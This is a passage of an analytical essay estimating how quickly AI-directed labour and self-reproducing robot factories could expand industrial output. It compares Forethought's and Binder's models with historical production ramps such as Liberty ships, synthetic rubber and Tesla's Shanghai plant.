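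Part of the remaining gap comes from the workers. *Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that plants' productivity is strongly related to the skills and occupations of their staff and how they organise tasks. Multiplying a gain from better workers by a gain from better firms therefore counts some of the same improvement twice. Another Census paper, *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, explores the idea that gaps widen when new firms experiment with an innovation and narrow after the less successful firms shrink or close. If that is right, some of the weaker plants have chosen the wrong product or process, which better scheduling won't fix, though an AI might choose better at the outset.

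A trial in India comes closer to testing management advice. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants and compared them with plants that got less help. Adopting the recommended practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories, and the firms opened more plants within three years. The firms seem not to have adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information, which an AI adviser could supply cheaply. But even if the plants could repeat that gain every year, which seems unlikely, tripling their productivity would take seven years. American aircraft plants did better under the pressure of wartime orders, but they built only about 40% more aircraft with the same labour and floor space.

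#### What happened when factories adopted AI

The most detailed evidence on AI in factories covers the years before chatbots became popular. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026) uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American plants and finds that 22.8% used any AI in 2021. The survey counted machine vision, AI-enabled robots and software for tasks such as scheduling and maintenance, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI that instructs workers.

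*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper from the same project, found that AI initially made plants less productive. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on how widely they used AI were 1.33% less productive, after adjustment for equipment, management practices and other digital technology. This average loss is small and depends on the method, since plants that used more AI looked more productive in the simplest comparison.

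McElheran and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing plants that did and did not report a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. They estimated that AI lowered productivity by about 44% at plants whose use of AI depended on having that expertise, a loss they don't consider typical. The estimate assumes that a plant's AI expertise affects its productivity only through its use of AI, which is hard to verify. The same method implies that plants without AI were 40% more productive per worker if they belonged to a firm that used AI elsewhere, so losses at one site may come with gains at another.

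Plants that adopted AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which contributed to their losses. About half of the loss at older plants came from abandoning management routines that had worked, such as tracking production targets. McElheran and colleagues also describe an American car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to change the process. If an AI put in charge of an existing factory interrupted this exchange, it would lose information that cameras might not capture.

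Plants that got through this period tended to do better later. Among younger plants, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Younger plants were also disrupted less at first, which suggests that an actor could avoid some disruption by designing new factories around AI. But new factories take longer to produce any output than existing ones.

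Davidson and Hadshar expect people and regulation to slow the spread of AI that directs workers, but few plant managers named these as barriers in 2021. McElheran and colleagues found that 43% cited cost and 28% couldn't identify a use for AI. Only 9% cited employees' attitudes, and about 1% cited uncertainty about regulations or standards. A well-funded actor with very capable AI would have less trouble covering the cost and finding uses. But constant monitoring of workers would probably meet more resistance than maintenance software did.

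Highly automated factories might show more clearly what AI management can achieve, but most of their output data comes from their owners, as with Figure's humanoid robot factory. More automation isn't always better, as Tesla found with its first Model 3 line.

### More manual workers

The last factor of 2 assumes that large numbers of office workers move into manual jobs once AI can do their old work. Davidson and Hadshar say this "could easily be another 2X" but give no source. Doubling the manual workforce would require as many people to switch as already do manual work.

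People can change jobs quickly in an emergency, as they did during the wartime expansion of American aircraft makers, but the government was also paying for new factories and tools then. Without new machinery, most of the extra workers would have to use the existing machines at night and on weekends. Wartime airframe plants used their equipment about 1.5 times as intensively as in peacetime. An actor that wants only one product could instead hire workers from other factories, so output of that product could much more than double, while output of other goods would fall.

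Some of the new workers would also need long training. A former accountant with a headset could probably learn to fasten panels much sooner than they could learn to wire a substation safely.

Putting more cautious numbers into the same sum gives a much smaller result:

| Gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious range | Basis of the cautious range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.15–1.4 | support agents' average gain; a typical warehouse worker reaching the 90th percentile |
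| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.17–1.7 | the Indian textile trial; a typical American plant reaching the 90th percentile |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5–2 | wartime use of equipment; Davidson and Hadshar's guess |
| All three | 12 | about 2–5 | |

These ranges come from very different settings, and they leave out anything an AI might do better than the best human workers and managers. A tenfold gain would depend on AI far outperforming those people. Even the cautious range would save one to two doublings for an actor that already had factories.

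AI direction would help much less where machines limit output. A better-run crew at the Army's shell plants would still need forges, and the Liberty shipyards needed cranes and prefabrication shops before labour hours per ship fell sharply. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this when estimating how fast automated factories could multiply. They combine gains from better workers and better firms into a factor of 6, then reduce it to between 2 and 4 because new factories are hard to build quickly.

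### Thinking time and waiting time

The effect of AI on the time needed to build a plant depends on how much of that time goes on thinking. Almost every step in a ramp includes some thinking and some waiting for a physical process:

| Step | Thinking work | Physical waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Product design | drawings, calculations, choice of parts | making and testing prototypes |
| Construction | site plans, schedules, permit applications | earthworks, steelwork, curing of concrete |
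| Tooling | tool designs, machine programs, orders | making, shipping and installing machines |
| Workforce | lessons, shift plans | practice |
| First units | tracing faults, planning corrections | running the line, inspecting and testing parts |
| Suppliers | finding and comparing firms, contracts | the suppliers' own construction and tooling |

An AI could write a permit application in minutes, but an official would still have to approve it. A company would have to wait for that approval, though a government could waive the permit.

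Suppose a ramp takes T months, and thinking work takes up a share c of its critical path. The thinking then takes cT months and the waiting takes (1 − c)T. If AI does the thinking s times faster and the waiting stays the same, the new total is

T' = T × [(1 − c) + c/s]

Computer scientists use the same equation, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it. For a 24-month ramp with c = 0.4 and s = 10, it gives

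24 × (0.6 + 0.04) = 15.4 months

Even if the thinking took no time at all, the ramp would still take 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 months. Making the AI infinitely faster would therefore save only one more month than making it ten times faster. The share of thinking work matters more:

| Share of thinking work, c | Months if thinking is 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 |
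| 0.4 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| 0.6 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 14.4 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

Historical schedules rarely allow a precise estimate of c, but Tesla's Shanghai plant allows a rough one. About six months passed between the agreement with the city and the groundbreaking, and Tesla began trial production eight months later. If the first six months were all thinking and negotiating and the next eight were all physical work, c would be 6/14, or about 0.43. The true share could be lower, because contractors were already preparing the ground in December, before the groundbreaking, or higher, because engineers must have spent part of the later months solving problems. A share of around 0.4 is therefore plausible for a company building a product it already makes.

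The share was probably lower for the first Liberty yards, which borrowed a finished design and did much of the remaining paperwork during construction. It was higher for Ford, which had to redraw the whole B-24. It should be highest for a new product, because the actor can't borrow a design, though its engineers would still have to build prototypes and see how they fail.

Thinking that runs alongside construction doesn't count towards c, because it isn't on the critical path. The formula can also overstate the saving, because another chain of steps, such as delivering machines, may become the longest once AI shortens the thinking.

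### Shortening the waiting time

The formula assumes that AI leaves the waiting time unchanged, but a better plan could shorten that too. A planner can overlap steps that people would normally do in sequence, simplify the product or use something that is easier to get. If this makes the physical part p times faster, the total becomes

T' = T × [(1 − c)/p + c/s]

In the 24-month example, p = 1.5 would cut the waiting from 14.4 months to 9.6 and the total to 10.6. With p = 2, the total would be 8.2 months. Once thinking is ten times faster, speeding up the physical part in this way saves far more time than speeding up thinking further.

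Human planners have already achieved savings of this size. xAI opened its first Memphis data centre about eight months sooner by renting gas generators instead of waiting for a grid connection. The Liberty ship programme simplified the ship design, and its yards welded large sections while earlier hulls still occupied the berths. In a chip plant, an AI that needed two rounds of test wafers instead of four would save about six months without speeding up any machines.

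These methods all have drawbacks. If construction starts before the design is finished, builders have to tear out work when the design changes. Doing several jobs at once takes more workers and machines than doing them one after another. Substitutes can also run out, and a second company looking for as many rental turbines as xAI would not have found enough. Some shortcuts fail, as the adapted machines at the Army's shell plant in Texas did, and even a very capable AI might have needed to press some steel to discover that problem.

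How much time AI could save also depends on how good the existing plan is. A Western company that normally needs two years for a new plant could save a lot by building the way Tesla did in Shanghai. Even with p = 2 and AI planners that think ten times faster, its 24-month project would take about as long as Tesla, with human planners, took from groundbreaking to trial cars. An actor that already builds at Tesla's pace would have much less waiting to remove, and to go faster it would need machines, parts and construction crews to arrive sooner.

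## Robots that build robots

AI-directed human labour could raise output only once, even if the gain were as large as Forethought's tenfold figure, because the number of workers would then limit production again. Robots able to do those workers' jobs would remove this limit, since factories can make more robots. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to enter its second phase at this point.

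At present, a company that builds a second factory has to find a second workforce. Binder says this is why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If machines did all the work, their owners could turn the output into more machines, which would produce still more output, and growth would compound. In the simplest version, machines and buildings worth K produce goods worth K/v a year, and a fraction δ of them wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows at a yearly rate of

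g = 1/v − δ

and doubles every (ln 2)/g years. The number of workers doesn't appear in the formula.

Forethought imagines a set of factories whose machines make parts for other machines. Together, the factories could reproduce the whole set, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many of the machines would be arms, vehicles and machine tools rather than humanoids.

A rising number of robots doesn't show that this loop has started. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates growth through conventional manufacturing from growth through robots that reproduce. It calculates that the number of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5% a year from 2025, doubling every 15 months, to equal the human population in 2050. Humanoid output is doubling faster than that now, but people still run the factories and their suppliers.

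### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought estimates how long the first doubling would take with today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to control it. One estimate compares what manufacturers own with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and a value added of $2.6 trillion, which is what its output was worth beyond the materials and services it bought. (Forethought prints billions, and its summary table turns the ratio upside down, but the calculation itself is the right way up.) Dividing one by the other gives

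5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This assumes that the new machines add nothing to output until the stock has doubled. If each machine started work as soon as it was finished, the stock would grow continuously and double in

ln 2 × 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 1.4 years

Forethought then adjusts its two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen it. The calculation also leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, but Forethought expects that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. Better management by AI might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, to about a year or less.

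The estimate covers only manufacturing, although factories also depend on mines, power stations and construction firms, which have capital of their own. It also counts output that can't become machinery, such as food and medicines, and ignores wear. If a tenth of the capital stock wore out each year, the estimate would rise from 1.4 years to 1.8.

The other estimate asks how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three shifts, and Forethought assumes that good AI direction would double its output again:

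$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

Forethought thinks a five-month doubling time is too short, for two reasons. First, the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the owner might spread over ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, the full cost of a new factory would fall on that year's robots, so this part of their cost would rise tenfold. Second, doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks, which would be enormously expensive if it were possible at all. Both problems shrink when the doubling time is about two years. Forethought then subtracts the cost of the human engineers and managers that AI would replace, and again arrives at about a year or less.

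It rightly gives this method less weight. The $40,000 wage would fall once robots could do the job, and a short payback time shows only that people would want to buy robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar reasoning and treats the result as a soft lower bound on growth, because outside investors would add their own money. Growth would then depend on how fast factories could build robots, which a payback time doesn't measure.

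Forethought is also inconsistent about its conclusion. The main text puts the first doubling at "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". The longer figure doesn't follow from the arguments just before it, several of which are that real robots would multiply faster than the hypothetical ones. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take 10 years at one year each and 30 years at three. Past growth supports the longer figure. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high, and the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently.

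### Binder's model of a whole economy

Binder's calculation includes the suppliers that Forethought's leaves out. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US government compiles them from company surveys, and the latest full set covers 402 industries in 2017.

A hypothetical economy with only steel and machines illustrates the method. Making $1 of machines a year takes $1 of existing machines and uses up $0.50 of steel. Making $1 of steel a year also takes $1 of machines. Each $1 of yearly machine output therefore needs $1.50 of machines, $1 to make the new machines and $0.50 to make the steel. If the owners install every new machine, the stock grows at a rate of 1/1.5, or 0.67 a year. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the rate falls to 0.57 and the stock doubles in about 1.2 years.

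The growth rate of an economy with hundreds of industries depends on their relative sizes. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow, and Binder applies it to the American tables. Binder finds that output would double roughly every year if robots and computers replaced all workers and production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017.

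*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, from the series behind Binder's article, adds the complications one at a time. Its growth rates give these doubling times:

| What the model includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| + cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| + costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
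| + construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| + people consuming about half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

According to Binder's article, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. This estimate is shorter than either figure in the last row, so it probably leaves out some of the other complications. Two to three years is a better estimate of the doubling time for an economy that still supports its people well.

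The price of robots also matters more than the article suggests. In the series, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, though Binder writes that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. In the base case, a robot costs $30,000 and can do any worker's job.

The doubling time of 1.2 years in the table corresponds to a yearly growth rate of 0.56, or growth by a factor of 1.75 each year. The number of aircraft built in the United States grew about that fast between 1939 and 1944. But aircraft makers could take workers, aluminium and machine tools from other industries, whereas Binder's economy has to expand all of its industries together.

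### The first years after full automation

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up about 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today, and construction almost 20%, compared with 5%. Today's economy would first have to build up the industries that make machines.

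*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* starts with a simple version of this problem. Investors divert a share s of the economy's yearly output into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If the automated sector needs capital worth v times its yearly output, this takes

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × v/s)

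years. Binder gets about five years if investors divert 13% of output, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, and about twelve years if they divert 0.1%. Round values of g = 0.6 and v = 3 come close to both results, with 4.5 and 12.5 years. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than three times as long, because the automated sector does most of its own growing.

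A fuller model covers 71 industries and requires that people consume no less than they do now. Binder uses energy output as a proxy for the size of the economy, because every industry needs energy and expanding power stations takes a lot of capital.

| Energy output | Plants run as now | Around the clock | Around the clock, half-year construction lag, half of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
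| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years | – |

Even after robots can do every job, total output takes several years to double. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most, since people still need most of them.

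The model starts at full automation and assumes that a planner then allocates investment perfectly. Real investors would hesitate and make mistakes, which would slow the transition. But companies would probably have automated much of their work before robots could do everything, which would shorten it.

An actor that mainly wants robots or weapons doesn't have to wait for the whole economy to double. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. The number of robots passes 20 million in about four years and reaches the hundreds of millions by year eight if plants run around the clock. Denain and Rivière get a similar result for the early years without any self-reproduction. If output in their plausible range kept tripling for a fourth year, factories would have built roughly 12 to 23 million humanoids by the end of that year.

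This is because few of the workers who make robots are in the robot factories. About 1% of one year's output could replace everyone in Denain and Rivière's plants for 10 million humanoids a year, but the supply of reducers would still limit production. The loop speeds up growth only once robots also work at the suppliers, in the machine-tool plants and on the building sites.

Binder's claim that a two-year head start means four times the production also assumes both sides are already growing at the full rate. In the model with plants running as they do now, the leader's energy output doubles after 4.3 years. A rival two years behind would by then have been expanding for 2.3 years, so the leader would have less than twice the rival's output. When the leader has reached eight times its starting output, its advantage is still only about 2.4 times, by interpolation. The rival could also catch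 up by consuming less. Part 1 of Binder's series describes two equal countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

### Faster estimates

Binder thinks automated factories would not keep using 2017 methods for long. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, using only existing or past technology. Companies without human workers could do without offices and human-resources departments. They could build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because a machine designed to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy. They could also return to older methods that used more labor and less machinery. Binder calculates that an economy using American methods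 from 1947 could reproduce itself more than twice as fast as one using today's.

Construction delays matter more at these speeds. If every machine takes τ years to start work after its owner has paid for it, the growth rate λ satisfies

λ = γ × e^(−λτ)

where γ is the rate without any delay. Solving this for a few cases gives the following doubling times:

| Delay | γ = 0.79 | γ = 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
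| None | 11 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Machines that are twice as productive halve the doubling time if there is no construction delay, but shorten it by less than a third if factories take two years to build. AI that improved production methods would therefore speed up growth much more if it could also get factories built sooner.

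Forethought expects growth to accelerate through the learning curve. If robots get cheaper as more are built, the same factories can produce them faster. Forethought collects estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are 1 to 10 doublings for most industries and about 3 for the whole economy. Computer chips are an extreme case, at 0.2. From these estimates, Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If costs halve after three doublings, each doubling cuts them by about 21%. The 14% fall in labour hours per doubling at the Calship yard corresponds to 4.6 doublings.

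The time needed for ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, then depends on both the starting speed and the learning rate:

| Robot doublings before the growth rate doubles | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 years | 30 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 13 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |

Some of the estimates behind this range measure research spending rather than units built, so they may not apply to robots. Forethought also warns that if one essential kind of machine or building got cheaper more slowly than the rest, it would slow the whole expansion. This is a serious problem for the faster rows of the table, since reducers, chip plants and power stations don't all improve at the same rate.

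Forethought thinks the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, and it cites examples from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweeds, floating plants that can double their mass in less than 48 hours, and a bacterium that doubles in less than ten minutes. It argues that biology may not set the limit, because an industry can sacrifice growth now to build something that lets it grow faster later, and an organism can't. But these organisms make only more of themselves, not steel or motors. To get from today's factories to such speeds, Forethought extends the learning curve over a billionfold increase in robot numbers, far beyond any data.

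One reader of Part 3 suggested making the machines smaller instead. Many industrial processes run about five times faster at a fifth of the size, and the reader estimated that a miniature economy built this way could double in about five weeks. Some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't speed up in the same way.

Todd estimated that production could reach up to a billion humanoids a year within five years. In response, an online commenter guessed that it would reach that level within about a year of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The commenter argued that such an AI could plan the conversion of existing factories in a week and carry it out in six months, and cited the gap between SpaceX and its slower rival Blue Origin as evidence of how much good management can achieve. Reaching a billion a year that soon would require output to double more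 than once a month and reducer makers to keep up. Even Tesla took eight months to get from groundbreaking to trial cars in Shanghai. The guess would be plausible only if the AI found a way to make robots without today's suppliers.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo and several colleagues, is a little less extreme. According to Knowt's study notes on the scenario, its factories make a million robots a month by mid-2028. The robot economy takes about a year to double at first, then doubles faster. A million a month is 12 million a year, which is above Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoids at the end of 2030. But the scenario's figure includes specialised factory equipment, so the two aren't quite comparable.

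Kokotajlo and Lifland say in the scenario's footnotes that it shows roughly the single most likely course of events and that their median date for human-level AI was somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. These revisions are about software. In the scenario, AI reaches a similar stage in early 2027, about 15 months before robot output reaches a million a month. If the same interval followed a mid-2028 date, robot output would reach that level in the autumn of 2029.

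### Tasks, suppliers and raw materials

Economists who doubt explosive growth often point to the work that machines can't do. In a model of automation, Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. They call the tasks that limit total output "weak links".

Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. A variant of Amdahl's law illustrates how much depends on those workers moving. Let x be the output of the automated tasks and z the output of the remaining ones, both relative to today:

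Y = 1 / (0.95/x + 0.05/z)

If nobody changes jobs, z stays at 1. Raising x to 20 then raises total output Y only about tenfold, and even infinite x raises it no more than 20-fold. If the freed workers raise z to 20 as well, output immediately reaches 20 times today's level. Binder's answer is therefore strong for work that people can learn quickly, but weaker for tasks like wiring substations, which take years to learn. Even a tenfold increase is more than three doublings, so weak links of this kind wouldn't prevent the first three.

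Specialised suppliers are a bigger problem in the early years. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small share of all the capital required and that an economy can compensate for long lead times by building more capacity, but acknowledged that the data might hide the bottleneck inside a larger industry. That is a real limitation, because a table of average purchases can't show that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest chips. The model also assumes American factories could expand production of goods the US now imports, but Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids.

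Part 3 also leaves out the current years-long wait for large transformers and turbines, because it comes from a backlog of orders rather than the time needed to build them. That is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for a decade. But an actor that starts now would have to join the queue or pay other buyers to give up their places.

Raw materials look like less of an obstacle. Mining is about 1% of output, and Part 1 estimates that if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment per ton, growth would slow from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Oil is the exception, because building a fourfold larger economy with today's methods would use up most of what remains. If the economy switched entirely to electricity from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, the growth rate would fall to 0.45 and the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 18. Binder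 agreed with a reader who said that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the real slowdown would be larger. An actor that needs a few million robots would be far from reaching these limits.

Binder treats construction time as a delay that slows growth without stopping it. Part 1 cites Tesla's Shanghai plant as evidence that factories can take about six months to build, but more than twice that time passed between Tesla's agreement with the city and trial production. In the model, an economy running its plants around the clock would still double in about 18 months if buildings took an average of two years to become useful and equipment took three months.

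Regulation could matter more, and Part 3's construction times assume there is none. Binder argues that strict rules would only push the factories elsewhere, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, adds that competition makes slow growth hard to maintain, since a country that holds back falls behind. This may be true over decades, but a small country that welcomed the factories would still have to buy its first machine tools, reducers and chips from the few countries that make them, and those countries could refuse to sell. A year's delay from permits or export controls would also use up much of a short lead in AI.

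### Are such robots near?

Binder's model does not predict when robots will be able to do all physical work. Grilo (2026) argues in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees. In the series, Binder contrasts its results with those of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add only modestly to growth, and says that forecasts like Acemoglu's amount to a prediction that full automation won't happen. Binder adds that this prediction may be right but is a claim about technology rather than economics.

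Binder's case for capable robots starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Some remote jobs, such as engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move, so an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have also done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades, which suggests that the hardware is good enough. But robots in 2026 still struggled with new objects and places, and putting a general AI model in charge didn't help overall in Anthropic's test. An AI might be able to do every remote job and still need years of practice data before it could work reliably on a building site.

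A more pessimistic argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement have proved harder to automate than reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The gap follows from assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows by only 22% a year. If capacity doubled every year instead, cognitive work would take about 3 years and physical work about 27. The example shows that a long gap is possible, but it isn't evidence about how much computation a robot needs.

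The journalist Timothy B. Lee takes a middle position in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Lee thinks humanoid robots are nowhere near good enough to replace people. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after a working prototype exists to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Waymo, for instance, already has working self-driving cars but will still need years to replace most taxi drivers.

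Lee's schedule implies a pace of growth similar to Forethought's and Binder's, though it sounds much slower. Manufacturers will have made about 70,000 humanoids in 2025 and 2026 together. Growing from that number to 100 million takes about 10.5 doublings, and reaching a billion takes about 14. Over 10 to 20 years, that means doubling every nine months to two years, which is close to the range Forethought gives for self-reproducing robots. Lee and the optimists therefore disagree mainly about when a good enough robot will exist.

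## The cases side by side, and an estimate of total time

Once a good enough robot exists, past production ramps are the best guide to the latency and doubling time to expect. American synthetic rubber and tanks in the Second World War are two more useful cases, because rubber production grew from almost nothing and many of the tanks came from converted civilian factories.

### Synthetic rubber and tanks

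Japan's entry into the war in December 1941 cut the United States off from nine-tenths of the world's rubber-producing countries, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. Two years earlier, the government had begun a small stockpile of natural rubber but had no plans for making an adequate substitute at home, according to *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1958), a study for the US Senate.

The companies were better prepared than the government. They had made preliminary plans for large plants in 1940, and before the attack they had agreed to share their trade secrets. The main product, GR-S, was equivalent to Germany's Buna-S, so chemists did not have to invent it. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives GR-S production as 3,271 long tons by mid-1942 and 756,000 in 1945, about 230 times as much.

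The plant at Institute, West Virginia, was built about as fast as Tesla's in Shanghai. Its rubber units were running seven months after their construction began in August 1942, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. Two units for styrene, an ingredient of the rubber, took nine months. At the site's busiest, nearly 7,000 men worked there, 12 hours a day, seven days a week.

Output was slow at first. Two months after its first shipment, the Institute plant had made a million pounds of rubber, or about 500 tons. That was a tenth of the rate of 30,000 tons a year that the government had set for each of the programme's first four plants. Those four were running by the end of 1942 but fell short of the goal.

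Officials refused further changes in technology from the summer of 1942, according to Time's *Toward a Triumph*. This spared the builders the kind of disruption Ford had at Willow Run. To anticipate the next shortage, the Rubber Survey Committee, a government panel, recommended that officials check in March 1943 whether the country had enough machinery to mix synthetic rubber and build tyres from it. Even so, forecasts were too high. Time's *Post-Baruch Report* forecast more than a million tons for 1944, but GR-S, the most common of about a dozen types, didn't reach that level even in 1945. Each type was better than natural rubber in at least one respect, but none was perfect.

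For tanks, Denain and Rivière give only growth rates. American output grew 2.57-fold a year before the demand shock and 4.47-fold a year after it. Soviet growth rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. The Soviet Union already had a large tank industry when Germany invaded in 1941, and it had to move many of its factories east, out of the German army's reach. Both probably held down its growth rate.

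### Eight ramps compared

| Ramp | Starting base | Earlier preparation | Latency | Fastest annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | few free berths | British design from the 1930s | 10–13.5 months | 2.4-fold |
| US military aircraft | 5,900 aircraft in 1939, over half civilian | designs begun before mid-1940, foreign orders from 1938 | 14 months (B-17), 18 (Willow Run) | 2.8-fold (fighters) |
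| US synthetic rubber | almost none | German product, company plans from 1940 | 7–9 months (Institute) | 4.65-fold |
| Ukrainian drones | workshops | hobby parts and free software | probably weeks to a few months | at least 2-fold |
| US artillery shells | 14,000 a month | old plants, still running | over 40 months (Mesquite) | about 1.5-fold |
| Tesla Shanghai | no plant in China | same car in production in California | 14 months | 3.4-fold |
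| TSMC Arizona | no plant on the site | two years' production in Taiwan | about 55 months | – |
| Colossus 1 | empty factory | chips and rental generators on the market | 4 months | 2.4-fold in 11 months |

(The latencies for Willow Run, Institute and Colossus 1 start with the building work, so they leave out earlier planning. Growth rates for single sites and whole industries are only loosely comparable.)

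| Ramp | What limited output, in rough order | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | berths, then cranes and prefabrication shops | 103 ships had dangerous fractures |
| US military aircraft | factories and machine tools, aluminium, workers | little known, but many finished aircraft needed refits |
| US synthetic rubber | plants for ingredients and rubber, then possibly tyre-making | no type was perfect |
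| Ukrainian drones | money and imported parts, then skilled engineers | the army accepted some failures |
| US artillery shells | shell bodies, then explosives and propellant | none known |
| Tesla Shanghai | building and production line, then suppliers | none known |
| TSMC Arizona | workers to install machines, then a stable process | none, according to TSMC |
| Colossus 1 | electricity | none known |

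Almost every fast starter had a working design before the time counted here began. Tesla and TSMC were copying production lines they already ran, and the Liberty yards and rubber plants made products first developed abroad. The main exception is the shell plant in Texas, where the Army took a risk on an unproven process and lost more than three years. An actor whose AI had just designed a new kind of robot would also have no working line to copy, so the latencies in the first table are probably too short for that actor.

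The first units also came slowly in nearly every case. A new plant's output in its first months is therefore a poor guide to what it can do, and a planner who needs machines by a certain date has to allow for the slow start.

Relieving one shortage usually exposed another, as it did for American aircraft makers. An AI that solved only the current shortage would then be held up by the next one. It could save more time by working out the whole sequence of shortages in advance and ordering what was needed for all of them, as the rubber committee tried to do.

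Product complexity explains less of the difference in speed than one might expect, because an existing civilian industry can offset it, as happened with drones and aircraft. Liberty ships were far bigger than either, but simple enough for workers new to shipbuilding to weld.

The other large difference is the state's power to redirect companies. The US government used that power during World War II, taking control of about 51 rubber plants according to ICIS, but did not use it to expand shell output after 2022. However, xAI built quickly without such power because it was one buyer in a large market for chips and generators. Eight ramps are too few to separate these influences.

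### Checking Epoch AI's demand shocks

Denain and Rivière's range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable demand shocks comes from dividing the annual multiplier after each shock by the one before it. They list six cases, and the last two columns here follow from their figures:

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
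| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| FPV drones, world | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| Shells, US and EU | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

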